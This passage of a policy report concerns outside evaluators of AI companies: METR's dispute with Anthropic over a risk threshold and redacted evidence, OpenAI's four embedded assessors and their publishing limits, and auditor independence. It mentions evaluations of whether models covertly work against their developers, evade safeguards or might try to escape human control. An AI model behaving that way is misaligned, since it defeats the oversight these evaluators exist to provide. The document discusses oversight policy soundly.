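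METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR depends on Anthropic for access, so this criticism is more persuasive than praise would have been.

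But readers could not check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and describe which important evidence it could not discuss. That is better than an unmarked gap, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement on the redacted points.

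METR's interests could bias its assessments in either direction. It takes no payment for them and relies on donations, many presumably from people who worry about AI, which might encourage alarm. It also receives free computing from the companies and needs them to grant it access again, which might make it reluctant to criticize them.

### OpenAI's four assessors and the promised auditors

After the Hugging Face attack Sam Altman promised that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a defined subject:

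| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of its monitoring, is planned | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access |
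| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's terms with OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, limit what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls its right to explain such conditions an essential part of the agreement.

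Critics said that OpenAI had delivered much less than Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under that rule, an employee who doubts a safety claim might well stay silent. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

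Another limit is that all four will study the same subjects, alignment and safeguards. That is a reasonable response to the summer's incidents, but an assessor who examines only misaligned models cannot correct a company's decision to ignore surveillance or emotional dependence. Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

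Auditors also have few specific claims to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone could verify or falsify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Until that changes, an evaluator's verdict is another expert's opinion. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to confirm or refute. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI tries this with four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers.

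In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, Anthropic and other companies also pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The deadline for hiring them is the end of December, but Reuters reported that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. The first auditors will therefore probably start work before those standards exist.

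Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. An auditor hired and paid by the company will find the second condition hard to meet, because the company can choose someone else next year. Officials could reduce this dependence by assigning auditors or paying them from a common fund. They could also require each auditor to publish what it asked to see and what the company withheld. METR and Apollo have already negotiated a partial right to publish this information.
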